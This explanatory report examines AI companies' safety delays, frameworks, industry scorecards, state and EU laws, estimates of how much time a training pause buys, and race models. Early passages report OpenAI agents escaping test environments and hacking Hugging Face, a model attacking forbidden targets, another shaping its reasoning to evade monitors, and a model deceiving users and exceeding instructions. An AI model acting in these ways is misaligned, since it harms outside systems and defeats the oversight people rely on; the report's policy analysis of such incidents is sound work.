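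On a sceptical reading, OpenAI was repairing a failure. A company whose software has just broken into another company's systems has to fix the weakness to reassure customers and reduce the risk of lawsuits, whatever it thinks about the dangers of advanced AI. California did sue on 18 November, over at least 80 incidents in which it says OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments. Both training pauses followed a breach, and the September one ended when OpenAI was satisfied with its repairs. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom considered the August effort genuine, but he also pointed out that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. He expected the length of such efforts to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify a model's alignment.

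Sceptics can also point to the release of Astra. OpenAI announced in a single post that the model was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough, then released it two days later, which left the public almost no chance to examine the case before the launch. The safety evidence was mixed. In tests modelled on the July attack, GPT-5.6 Sol went after forbidden targets 56% of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. But Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read, which made that reasoning harder to monitor, and it sometimes evaded the monitors when testers told it to. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that an absence of observed failures does not prove a model reliable.

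The training pauses were mostly repairs after a breach, so they are weak evidence of whether OpenAI would stop without one. The delay to Astra was partly restraint, because the framework required OpenAI to act on a test result before that model had caused any known harm outside the company. The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence of restraint, since no publicly known accident involving that model forced it. But OpenAI also had commercial reasons for that decision, because a model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a poor product, and the company was already under heavy scrutiny.

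Jackson credits OpenAI for the cancellation and the pauses before it, but objects that a private company should not decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. OpenAI ran the tests on GPT-6.1, set the standard and judged the result. It could have set a lower standard and released the model in October, and outsiders might never have learned how close the decision was.

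## When company rules failed to slow a release, and what holds a company to its word

Since 2024, OpenAI, Google and xAI have all faced reports that they rushed safety tests or released models without the safety information the public had been led to expect. Few of these episodes clearly violated the company's own framework, because frameworks seldom specify how long a test must last or which releases need a report.

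### Rushed tests, late reports and missed deadlines

The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed GPT-4o's safety tests into one week to meet a launch date in May, and had invited staff to the launch party before testing began. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but acknowledged the launch had been stressful for its teams.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that short tests had become normal at OpenAI. Testers had six months with GPT-4 but now got days, sometimes less than a week (City AM, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*). Eight people familiar with the work told the Financial Times about the change and described fewer resources and less thorough tests (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). OpenAI told the paper that automation had made its tests faster. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the story, a spokesperson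 pointed to the company's newly updated Preparedness Framework. That update had stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk (Goldman and Kahn, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, 2025).

OpenAI's explanation is plausible for some tests, because software can put thousands of questions to a model overnight. But software cannot do much to shorten a trial in which novices attempt laboratory work with a model's help, or a search for flaws by outside experts. To tell whether testing got worse, one would need to know which tests OpenAI ran, how many hours experts spent on them, and whether the company had the results before it set the launch date. The press reports are good evidence that deadlines put pressure on testers, but weaker evidence that OpenAI missed a danger.

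Staff, too, may not know whether the company is keeping its promises. A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete that details of safety procedures were closely held: "I could never really tell what we had promised".

In 2025 three companies also released models without a safety report, or well before publishing one:

| Model | Release | Safety report | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | March 2025 | About three weeks later | The release was "experimental", and Google had tested the model internally |
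| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | April 2025 | No separate report | It was not a frontier model |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | About six weeks later | An adviser to xAI said the company had tested for dangerous abilities |

Google's explanation is weak, because the company opened the "experimental" model to free users within days. OpenAI's explanation is reasonable if a model adds no new dangerous ability, but OpenAI itself decides which models count as frontier. If Google had refused to release Gemini 2.5 Pro without a report, the model would have come out up to three weeks later, or on time if staff had written the report sooner.

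Some companies have missed deadlines for publishing their safety frameworks. Those that signed the Seoul pledge in May 2024 were supposed to publish one by the next summit, in France in February 2025. Six still hadn't done so by December 2025. xAI published a draft in time for the summit and promised a revised version by 10 May. TechCrunch reported that the date passed without public comment from xAI. The company then released Grok 4 before publishing the finished framework on 20 August, 102 days late.

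### What the scorecards measure

Starting in July 2023, the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from AI companies on matters such as testing, security and public reporting. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the 16 companies that signed, trying to measure more systematically whether they kept their promises.

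The team turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company rewards outsiders who find flaws in its systems. A company earned a point only if its own publications, up to the end of 2024, contained enough evidence that it had done what it promised. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, or 76%. The whole team settled the rest.

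The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, and Apple came last with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper gives two averages for this commitment, 17% and 22.9%, but its other figures support the lower one. Three companies met two of the three requirements, and the two others with any points can have met only one each:

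(3 × 2 + 2 × 1) / (16 × 3) = 8/48, or about 17%.

A company can score zero because it did nothing or because it disclosed nothing, and it has good reasons not to disclose how it guards its model weights. Fourteen companies scored 100% for labelling AI-generated sound and images, but many of them did so because they made no models that produce either. The scores also can't show whether the commitments changed anything, since every company earned the point for describing what its models can do, and such descriptions also help sell the models. None of the 30 questions covers delays, so a company could score 100% without ever having postponed a model.

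The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index relies more on expert judgement. Its staff collected evidence on nine companies under 37 headings, up to 3 June 2026, and five of the companies also answered a survey. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew best, deciding how much weight to give each piece of evidence, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The highest grade for safety frameworks was Anthropic's B−.

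The index has more information about delays than the White House study. It found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making the pledge depend on what competitors do. But the institute acknowledges that it cannot check companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are true. It also campaigns for slower AI development, and one of the index's 37 headings is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement the institute organised, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence. A company can therefore lose marks for disagreeing with the institute about policy.

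The two companies with the highest grades, Anthropic and OpenAI, account for thirteen of the fifteen known safety delays since 2019. Companies with better safety practices may be more willing to wait, but both the grades and the list of delays depend on what companies disclose. A secretive company would get low grades and have few known delays even if it often held models back.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

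Researchers could compare the American chemical industry's promises with an independent measure of harm, which scorecards for AI companies lack. The industry's reputation fell sharply in the 1980s, especially after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In October 1989 its main trade association adopted Responsible Care, a set of codes with more than 100 management practices, and required every member to take part. Members set their own targets and graded their own progress. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but never did in the programme's first decade.

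King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, published in 2000, tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They studied 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. American law required these facilities to report their releases of toxic chemicals every year. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by how poisonous they were, and then estimated how much a facility of a given size and type would normally release:

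relative emissions = actual emissions − predicted emissions.

If a facility released 130 units and similar ones of its size released 100, its relative emissions would be 30 units above normal. (King and Lenox then put these differences on a common scale.)

Companies that joined Responsible Care were dirtier than others in the same line of business, and after joining they improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, the difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant. Their results give no sign that the programme made members improve faster, and some sign that members improved more slowly.

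The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. Non-members improved faster after 1990 than before, while members improved at about the same rate as before. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to non-members. They add that members may have reported their early emissions more fully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start.

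They attribute the poor result to the codes working as a "smoke screen". A careless company could join, adopt the required procedures on paper and look much like a careful one. Outsiders then had less reason to pressure it.

AI frameworks have some of the same weaknesses as Responsible Care. Companies choose their own thresholds, mostly judge their own compliance, and can point to a published document after an accident. But AI frameworks might work better, because only a handful of companies build frontier models, and they are easier to watch than the roughly 160 members Responsible Care had by 1996. Nobody could check this by running the same study, which measured routine pollution. AI frameworks mainly address rare disasters, for which no yearly figures exist.

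King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the American nuclear industry's own safety body, which earlier research had judged highly successful. The institute twice passed its findings about a member to the government regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one of those cases. The nuclear industry was small, like frontier AI, but its companies competed with each other much less, and a regulator was ready to act.

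An industry representative responded to the study by telling the Duke Chronicle (2002) that Responsible Care had replaced its old codes with a modern management system, and that a new security programme required outside verification. King later concluded that successful programmes usually have pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation behind them, and often use third parties to check compliance (Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*).

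### Who can make a broken promise expensive

A company has a financial reason to keep a safety promise when breaking it would probably cost more than waiting. The cost of breaking it depends on how likely outsiders are to find out and what they can do about it. Several groups can raise that cost without a new law.

**Customers** can leave, or write safety conditions into their contracts. A bank that gives an AI agent access to its systems has strong reason to care whether the developer can control it. But most customers also want the best model available, and few can check a developer's tests themselves.

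**Staff** can object publicly or resign, but they can only hold a company to a promise if they know what it was.

**Insurers** can charge more for poor safety practices or refuse cover, but they have less influence over the worst disasters. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a lawsuit by four advocacy groups against five AI developers, cites a warning in Anthropic's share-offering documents that the insurance industry as a whole may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If no insurer will cover a catastrophe, no premium reflects its risk, and the company has less financial reason to prevent it.

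Investors can sue over false statements in such documents, so a safety claim there carries more legal risk than the same claim in a blog post. But investors also lose money when a competitor launches first, and many would rather a company disclose a risk than delay a product because of it.

Reputation affects all of these groups, but companies in the same industry partly share it. After Bhopal, the public blamed the chemical industry as a whole, including companies with good records. If one AI company's model causes a disaster, careful developers' reputations will probably suffer too, and the careless company will bear only part of the damage.

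### Laws that back a company's own rules

California, New York and the European Union have given some company promises legal force:

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025; fines possible from August 2026 |
| Framework | Publish it and follow it | Publish it and follow it | Give it to the European Commission and follow it |
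| Can it stop a release? | Only if the company's own framework does | Only if the company's own framework does | Yes, if the company finds the risk unacceptable |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

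SB 53's strictest duties apply to frontier model developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must review their frameworks every year and publish any significant change within 30 days (National Law Review). They must also publish a safety report by the time they release a new frontier model, so a delay like that of Grok 4's report would now probably be illegal. A company can be fined for breaking its own framework, but only the state's attorney general can bring the case (Morrison Foerster, 2025).

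The fines are small. A company with $500 million in annual revenue earns about $1.4 million a day, so California's maximum fine for one violation is less than a day's revenue. The European maximum is 3% of annual revenue, or about eleven days' worth, for any company large enough that this exceeds the €15 million minimum. If a company would lose its lead by delaying a release six weeks, it might choose to pay the Californian fine. It would worry more about the publicity or a court order to stop.

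The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. Illinois has since passed its own law.

The EU code is voluntary, but following it is one way to comply with the binding AI Act. A company that signs the code's safety chapter agrees to set its own limits on acceptable risk and to proceed only with models that stay within them. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI signed that chapter. Meta refused to sign the code, so it has to show in other ways that it complies with the Act. The Commission can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, a power that neither state law provides.

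### Enforcement so far

No company is publicly known to have been fined under SB 53 or the EU's rules for general-purpose models, and the RAISE Act has not yet taken effect. The most detailed public accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026 from the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies. OpenAI had rated the hacking ability of GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, as High. The Midas Project argued that this rating required safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

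OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework (Fortune, 2026). It said the extra safeguards were needed only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and it believed this model could not. But the company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". If the Midas Project was right, OpenAI should have added the safeguards before release, even if that meant waiting. A regulator would struggle to prove a violation when the company that wrote the rule can offer a second reasonable reading.

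The July attack on Hugging Face exposed another gap. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). The attack caused nothing on that scale, and the law did not cover it. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, called the gap a mistake.

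In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law it had lobbied against a year earlier. One expert told Fortune (2026) that stricter rules might also make it harder for competitors to catch up with OpenAI.

California's November lawsuit against OpenAI relied on older laws. The first page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested models in secure environments under constant oversight, while failing "to comply with its own internal policies". It also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation, and says the company answered subpoenas largely with public information and "self-serving blog posts" (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*).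 No court has ruled on these allegations.

The unfair competition law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, far less than SB 53 allows, but a court can count many violations and order a company to change its practices. The case could also make voluntary safety promises riskier to break, because a company could be liable for misleading people about whether it kept them.

That would also make specific promises riskier to write, because a prosecutor can check a promise of 30 days of testing more easily than a promise of "appropriate" testing. SB 53 creates the same incentive, since it punishes companies for breaking their frameworks but lets them decide how much to promise. Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, though it gave other reasons. Singer and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify* that California has to decide how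 detailed frameworks should be as it puts the law into practice. Without a minimum standard, companies can reduce their legal risk by promising less.

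## How much time a delay really buys

Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining very substantial. A day after he announced it, the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Both can be right, because Amodei was measuring Anthropic's lead over its rivals, while the group was estimating when far more capable AI will arrive.

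Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives the group's figure as a median and thinks it is slightly too low. Anthropic's minimum delay is 42 days, so the effective delay would be between

2 / 42 = 4.8% and 3 / 42 = 7.1%

of the nominal one.

### Six weeks as a share of a lead

Amodei compared the delay with the gap between American frontier companies, usually a few months at most. StanislavKrym also quotes him as saying that these companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Anthropic leads its nearest American rival by 90 days, 42 days is almost half of that lead. It is between 12% and 23% of a lead of 6 to 12 months over China. (Not everyone measures the American lead in months. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the real advantage over China is about nine times as much computing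 power.)

Investors did not seem to mind. ABC News reported that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, eleven days after the company went public. But a single day's price also reflects a lot of other news, and investors may have expected a longer delay or thought the lost time would not matter.

A lead matters to a company because it wants to be first, but judging safety requires asking when a particular capability will exist at all. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines pacing as controlling when developers create AI above a specified level of capability. An estimate of effective delay therefore has to name the capability, since the same hold can postpone one by weeks and another by hours.

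### Where the lost days go

Anthropic postponed a training run but did not stop its research. Its staff can spend December looking for better training methods and use them in January, so the run may need less time or produce a stronger model.

Anthropic could also use the chips it had set aside for pretraining to run experiments, continue reinforcement learning on existing models or serve customers. Postponing one pretraining run mostly changes the order in which a company uses its chips. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, argue that a proposal slows AI development only if it reduces an input, such as chips or labour, or makes the company use its inputs less efficiently. In their example, a company uses 64% of its computing power to make AI more capable. They estimate that capping this share at 15% from January 2027 would delay rapid, AI-driven progress by about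 a year.

Anthropic reduced one input to AI development when it moved more than 100 technical employees to work such as alignment. This may delay more powerful systems longer than postponing the run would, but Lifland's estimate of a two-to-three-day delay covers only the postponement.

A company can also recover a week after pretraining by adding engineers to finish reinforcement learning early or by cutting a week of safety tests. Cutting tests gives up some of the protection that the delay was supposed to provide. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* identifies two conditions for rapid progress after a restriction on training: the restriction ends suddenly, and developers can largely catch up to where they would have been. A six-week postponement with a provisional end date comes close to meeting both.

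Finally, the old date may not have been firm. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the next few weeks on later stages anyway. The company had published safety documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, which is consistent with that suspicion but also with a real plan to start the next model that month. Another commenter thought that someone at the company would expose a fake delay. Shareholders could also sue Anthropic if it misled them. A training schedule written before the decision would be much better evidence, and embedded evaluators could ask to see one.

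### From 42 days to two

The following example uses invented numbers to convert a nominal delay into an effective one.

1. **Count the announced days.** A company planned to start pretraining on 20 November and starts on 1 January, 42 days later.
2. **Subtract the days it would have lost anyway.** Its engineers would not have been ready until 27 November. That leaves 35 days.
3. **Subtract what better methods and new chips save.** The run would have taken 90 days. In the normal year that Anthropic describes in its policy, chips and methods together increase the effective scale of training 9 times. Over 35 days, they increase it 9^(35/365) = 1.23 times. The same training now takes 90 / 1.23 = 73 days, which saves 17 and leaves 18.
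4. **Subtract the time saved later.** Extra staff shorten reinforcement learning by 5 days. The finished model is 13 days late.

The effective delay is 13 days, or 31% of the nominal delay, for anything this model would have been the first to do. Faster research would shorten it further. At twice the normal pace, step 3 would save 31 days instead of 17, and the hurried reinforcement learning would recover the rest of the delay. In practice the company might keep the 90-day run, which would make customers wait longer but give them a stronger model.

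The delay shrinks again for an ability that only a later model will have. While the company waits for the new model, its researchers keep working with the old one. Suppose the new model would make research 1.2 times as fast. Over 13 days, the company does 13 days' worth of research at the old speed when it could have done 15.6. It is 2.6 days of work behind, and at the new speed it catches up in

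2.6 / 1.2 = 2.2 days.

In general, if a model is *d* days late and makes research *s* times as fast as its predecessor did,

delay to later capabilities = *d* × (1 − 1/*s*).

The result is close to the AI Futures estimate only because of the numbers chosen, so it does not confirm that estimate. But it shows how six weeks can shrink to two days even if the company keeps its promise.

Some of the same subtractions also reduce how much of its lead Anthropic loses. A rival gains on Anthropic in the market only by the number of days the finished model is late, 13 in the example. Amodei's comparison therefore holds in full only if the finished model is also six weeks late.

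### The 14-day waiting period

Anthropic's second measure applies after training. The company waits 14 days before using a new model to help improve later ones. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that the wait is an experiment and covers each model that "advances the frontier". Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days at first and to let an agency extend that.

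With the same invented speed-up, one 14-day wait delays later capabilities by

14 × (1 − 1/1.2) = 2.3 days.

That is about as much as the 42-day postponement achieved, with a third of the waiting. Researchers cannot recover the time by preparing better for a training run, because the model has already finished training. The rule also applies to each such model, so if the company trains six in a row, the waits add up to 14 days of effective delay. If it later produces a new model every week, its researchers will always be about two models behind, and each wait will set them back further.

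The AI Futures Project estimated the effect of keeping such a rule throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research:

| Waiting period | Delay to a Superhuman AI Researcher | Delay to Top-Expert-Dominating AI |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

A Superhuman AI Researcher matches the best human AI researchers and can fully automate their work. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes it as roughly the point at which a company would rather have only its AI systems doing research than the world's best human researchers without any AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than the best human experts at virtually every task, so it could automate nearly all office work. The waits delay Top-Expert-Dominating AI more because it comes later, when more waits have accumulated and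 AI is doing more of the research.

In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the group's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. During the wait, researchers would carry on with the best model already in use, which would be only slightly behind the new one. Amodei had written that "even an extra year or two" before critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. By Gould and Bostock's estimate, the 60-day rule would add about a third of a year.

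These figures depend on strict rules. Lifland assumed the 60-to-90-day wait would start in January 2027 and cover every improvement to a model, however small, and called this assumption generous. Anthropic's rule covers only models that advance the frontier, so a company could make many small improvements without having to wait.

The length of the delay also depends on when the wait starts. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, points out that it could start with the first saved copy of a model, the final one, or any copy similar enough to the final one. If a company counts from an early copy and keeps training, a 14-day wait may end before the model is finished. A company that already tests each new model for ten days before its researchers can use it would add only four days by adopting a 14-day rule.

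### How the AI Futures Project makes its estimates

The group's model simulates a company's progress towards AI that can do its research. An early milestone is an Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The group estimates how much effective compute such an AI would need. From there, AI speeds up research, which produces better AI, and the simulation follows this loop until it reaches the later milestones.

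The group first estimated the compute needed for an Automated Coder from METR's measurements of the longest coding tasks that AI can complete. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge "huge weaknesses" in that method, partly because nobody knows how long a task an Automated Coder would have to manage. They now prefer coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. They subtract 1 from the uplift, estimate how often the result doubles, and project it forward. For example, if programmers work 1.5 times as fast today, the result is 0.5. It doubles to 1 when they work twice as fast, and to 2 when they work three times as fast.

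One can estimate a rule's effect by running the simulation with and without the rule and comparing the dates. The inputs are uncertain, so the group runs many combinations of them and reports the median. Lifland stresses that the results for the 60-to-90-day wait vary widely around the median.

The model had recently got an important forecast wrong. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. The AI Futures Project inferred that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of its model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November at under 4%. The group responded by keeping only the simulations that matched METR's estimate, but reached no firm conclusion about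 why the model had been wrong.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts had also changed a lot before that. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. In November all the project's forecasters thought a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down.

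A single assumption can change these dates by more than any of the delays. ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, built a variant in which AI is slower to learn whether a good test result will be useful in the real world. This variant puts the arrival of Top-Expert-Dominating AI in February 2029, or in June 2027 if it uses the AI Futures Project's faster rate of learning.

A forecast that is off by 20 months can still estimate the delay accurately, because the delay is the difference between two dates from the same model, and an error that moves both dates equally cancels out. A mistake about how much AI speeds up research does change the estimate, because a waiting period works by withholding that speedup. If a new model makes research only 1.05 times as fast, a 14-day wait delays later capabilities by less than a day.

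*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a very different model. It assumes that better software cannot drive runaway progress without more chips. Under that assumption, if computing power grows half as fast, the length of the tasks AI can complete also grows half as fast. Cutting the growth of computing power would therefore slow progress a great deal. A waiting period, such as postponing one training run, would have little effect on the long-term trend if the company kept adding chips and using them.

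The finding that Anthropic's postponement buys little time is therefore more reliable than the exact figure of two to three days or the estimates for waiting periods. It does not hold if the delayed model is itself the first to reach the dangerous capability. If the AI Futures Project is right that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, the model that Anthropic plans to start training in January could be the first. The postponement would then delay the capability by as long as it delays the model, which could be weeks.

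The group is also not neutral about pacing. Lifland wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, and an estimate that smaller steps achieve little supports his position. But the same post calls the 14-day wait "non-negligible" and supports a longer one. Other researchers can also run the model themselves, as Gould and Bostock did.

### Which stage to hold

The table shows the most that a one-week hold at each stage would achieve with the numbers from the example, if no rival had the same capability:

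| What the company holds for a week | Delay to more capable AI later | Other danger it delays |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | About 0.4 days | Theft of the new model's weights, by up to 7 days |
| Reinforcement learning | Up to 1.2 days | Abilities the model learns at this stage, by up to 7 days |
| Use of the new model in capability research | About 1.2 days | None, if the company releases the model on time |
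| General release | Almost none | Misuse by the public, by up to 7 days |

A week's hold on using a new model in research slows the process by which AI builds better AI about three times as much as a week's delay to pretraining. Stopping reinforcement learning can slow the process as much, but only if the company cannot make up the time later. A hold on general release barely slows it because the company's researchers can keep using the model.

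Postponing pretraining gives the security team the full length of the delay to prepare before training starts, even if engineers later make up most of the lost time. This fits Anthropic's stated aim of better protecting the weights.

A stricter rule could stop a company from training the next version until it has finished testing the current one. annawang decided against this because developers would have an incentive to set aside fewer versions for testing, and because better methods would accumulate during the wait and could then cause a sudden jump in capability when training resumed.

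Another option is to combine a waiting period with a cap on computing power for capability research. elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, expect the cap to slow progress immediately and the waiting period to have more of its effect in the long term. They consider caps about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, and would use both if politics allowed.

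## What rivals do when one company waits

A company that delays a dangerous capability can keep it from existing only until a competitor develops it. Competitors may use the delay to catch up, or they may wait as well.

### Why each company may go ahead

Suppose two AI companies are ready to train more powerful models. Each can go ahead, or wait until it has better safeguards. They share a market worth 100. If both do the same thing, each gets 50. If only one waits, it gets 20 and its rival gets 80. Each company that goes ahead also adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a disaster, which would cost each of them 200. These invented numbers give the following expected payoffs:

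| | B waits | B goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | A 50, B 50 | A 0, B 60 |
| **A goes ahead** | A 60, B 0 | A 10, B 10 |

A gains 10 by going ahead, whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both go ahead and get 10 each, though they could have had 50 each if both had waited. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond, whom thezvi quotes, thinks the leading American companies feel locked into one with each other and, to a lesser extent, with China.

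A worse disaster changes the result. By going ahead, a company gains 30 in market share and adds 10 percentage points of risk, so it breaks even when the disaster would cost it

30 / 0.10 = 300.

If each company would lose 400 in the disaster, A does better by waiting even when B goes ahead (−20 against −30). Geoffrey Irving uses this logic to argue that companies should stop even if their rivals don't. He thinks the danger is now so great that they are not in a prisoner's dilemma. But most of the victims would be outside the companies, so a company that counts only its own losses may go ahead when society would want it to wait.

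The table also shows the choice as a single event, but companies face it again with every model. A company can wait this time in the hope that its rival will wait next time, if each can check what the other did. Amodei gives this as the main reason for embedded evaluators.

### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety several teams would give up to be the first to build an AI powerful enough to transform the world. Each team has a random level of skill and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Its progress is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the most progress wins. The chance that the winner's AI causes a disaster is 1 − *s*.

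Every team gets 0 if there is a disaster. Otherwise, the winner gets 1 and the losers get 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that every team knows the others' skill, and that the leader is ahead of the next team by Δ. The follower can overtake only by choosing a safety level below *s* − Δ, which is also the most it could expect from winning. By losing, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*. It therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

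*s* − Δ ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, which means *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader chooses the highest safety level that meets this condition. With full enmity (*e* = 1), that level equals the size of its lead. If enmity falls by half, that level doubles.

The number of teams matters, and so does what they know. If skill ranges from 0 to 4 and enmity is full, the model gives these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
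|---|---|---|
| No team's skill, including its own | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own skill | 8% | 33% |
| Every team's skill | 23% | 45% |

With more teams, the top two tend to be closer together, so the leader can take fewer precautions without being overtaken. Information about the teams' capabilities adds risk because a team that knows it is weak, or only just ahead, cuts safety to stay in the race. There are exceptions. For example, if the teams care little who wins, an extra team can lower the risk, because the best of many teams is likely to be more skilled.

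The result on information weakens the case for companies publishing what their AI systems can do, since rivals can learn from the same publications how close the race is. But teams in the model cannot check each other's safety measures or make an agreement based on them, which is the main thing transparency might allow.

The model makes many other simplifications. Each team chooses its safety level once and cannot react to the others. A single winner takes everything, and only the winner can cause a disaster. In reality, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, long before anyone had won. The model also assumes that no customer, court or government rewards a team for being careful, that no team can use another's safety methods, and that every gain in safety reduces progress by an equal amount. It explains well why close races are dangerous, but its percentages are not forecasts.

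### How long the gaps allow a company to wait

The gaps that Amodei cites, usually a few months at most between American companies and 6 to 12 months at most over China, limit how long a hold can keep a capability from appearing if everyone else carries on at the same speed:

| Who waits | Who reaches the capability next | Longest effective delay |
|---|---|---|
| A company that is behind | The leader already has it | None |
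| The leading company alone | An American rival | A few months |
| All American frontier companies | A Chinese developer | About 6 to 12 months |
| American and Chinese companies | A newcomer, or a thief | No fixed limit |

An agreement among American companies could therefore allow a delay several times as long as the leader could manage alone. Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, quotes his warning that if they slow down by more than this, Chinese projects "will pull ahead".

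A company also uses up its lead by waiting. If it is 90 days ahead and finishes a model 42 days late, it has 48 days left. After a second delay of the same length it has 6, and a third would put it behind its rivals unless they slowed down too.

The gap with China is harder to predict than the gap between American companies, because China appears much further behind in computing power than in model quality. The Decoder reported an analysis, cited by Anthropic, in which Huawei would have only 4% of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Yet Chinese developers remain close to the frontier, which Anthropic attributes partly to smuggled chips and to the use of American computing power through data centres abroad. If Anthropic is right, stricter enforcement could lengthen the American lead and leave more time for safety work. But its explanation supports the argument it makes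 in the same policy paper, that democracies must defend their lead in computing power.

Open-weight models also limit what a company can achieve by waiting. Once another developer publishes the weights of a model with the same dangerous ability, the company can no longer keep that ability from criminals by holding back its own model. Hammond worries that defenders have little time to prepare for open-weight models that can hack as well as Anthropic's Mythos.

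### Does caution spread?

Amodei believes that competition can also make companies more careful, which he calls a "race to the top". When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice it has adopted, he asks them to tell the employers they turned down. "Almost without fail", he writes, those employers then become much more interested in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect among customers and in the media. Companies can also adopt safety methods that a rival has published, and the public can use published risk analyses to demand more of every company.

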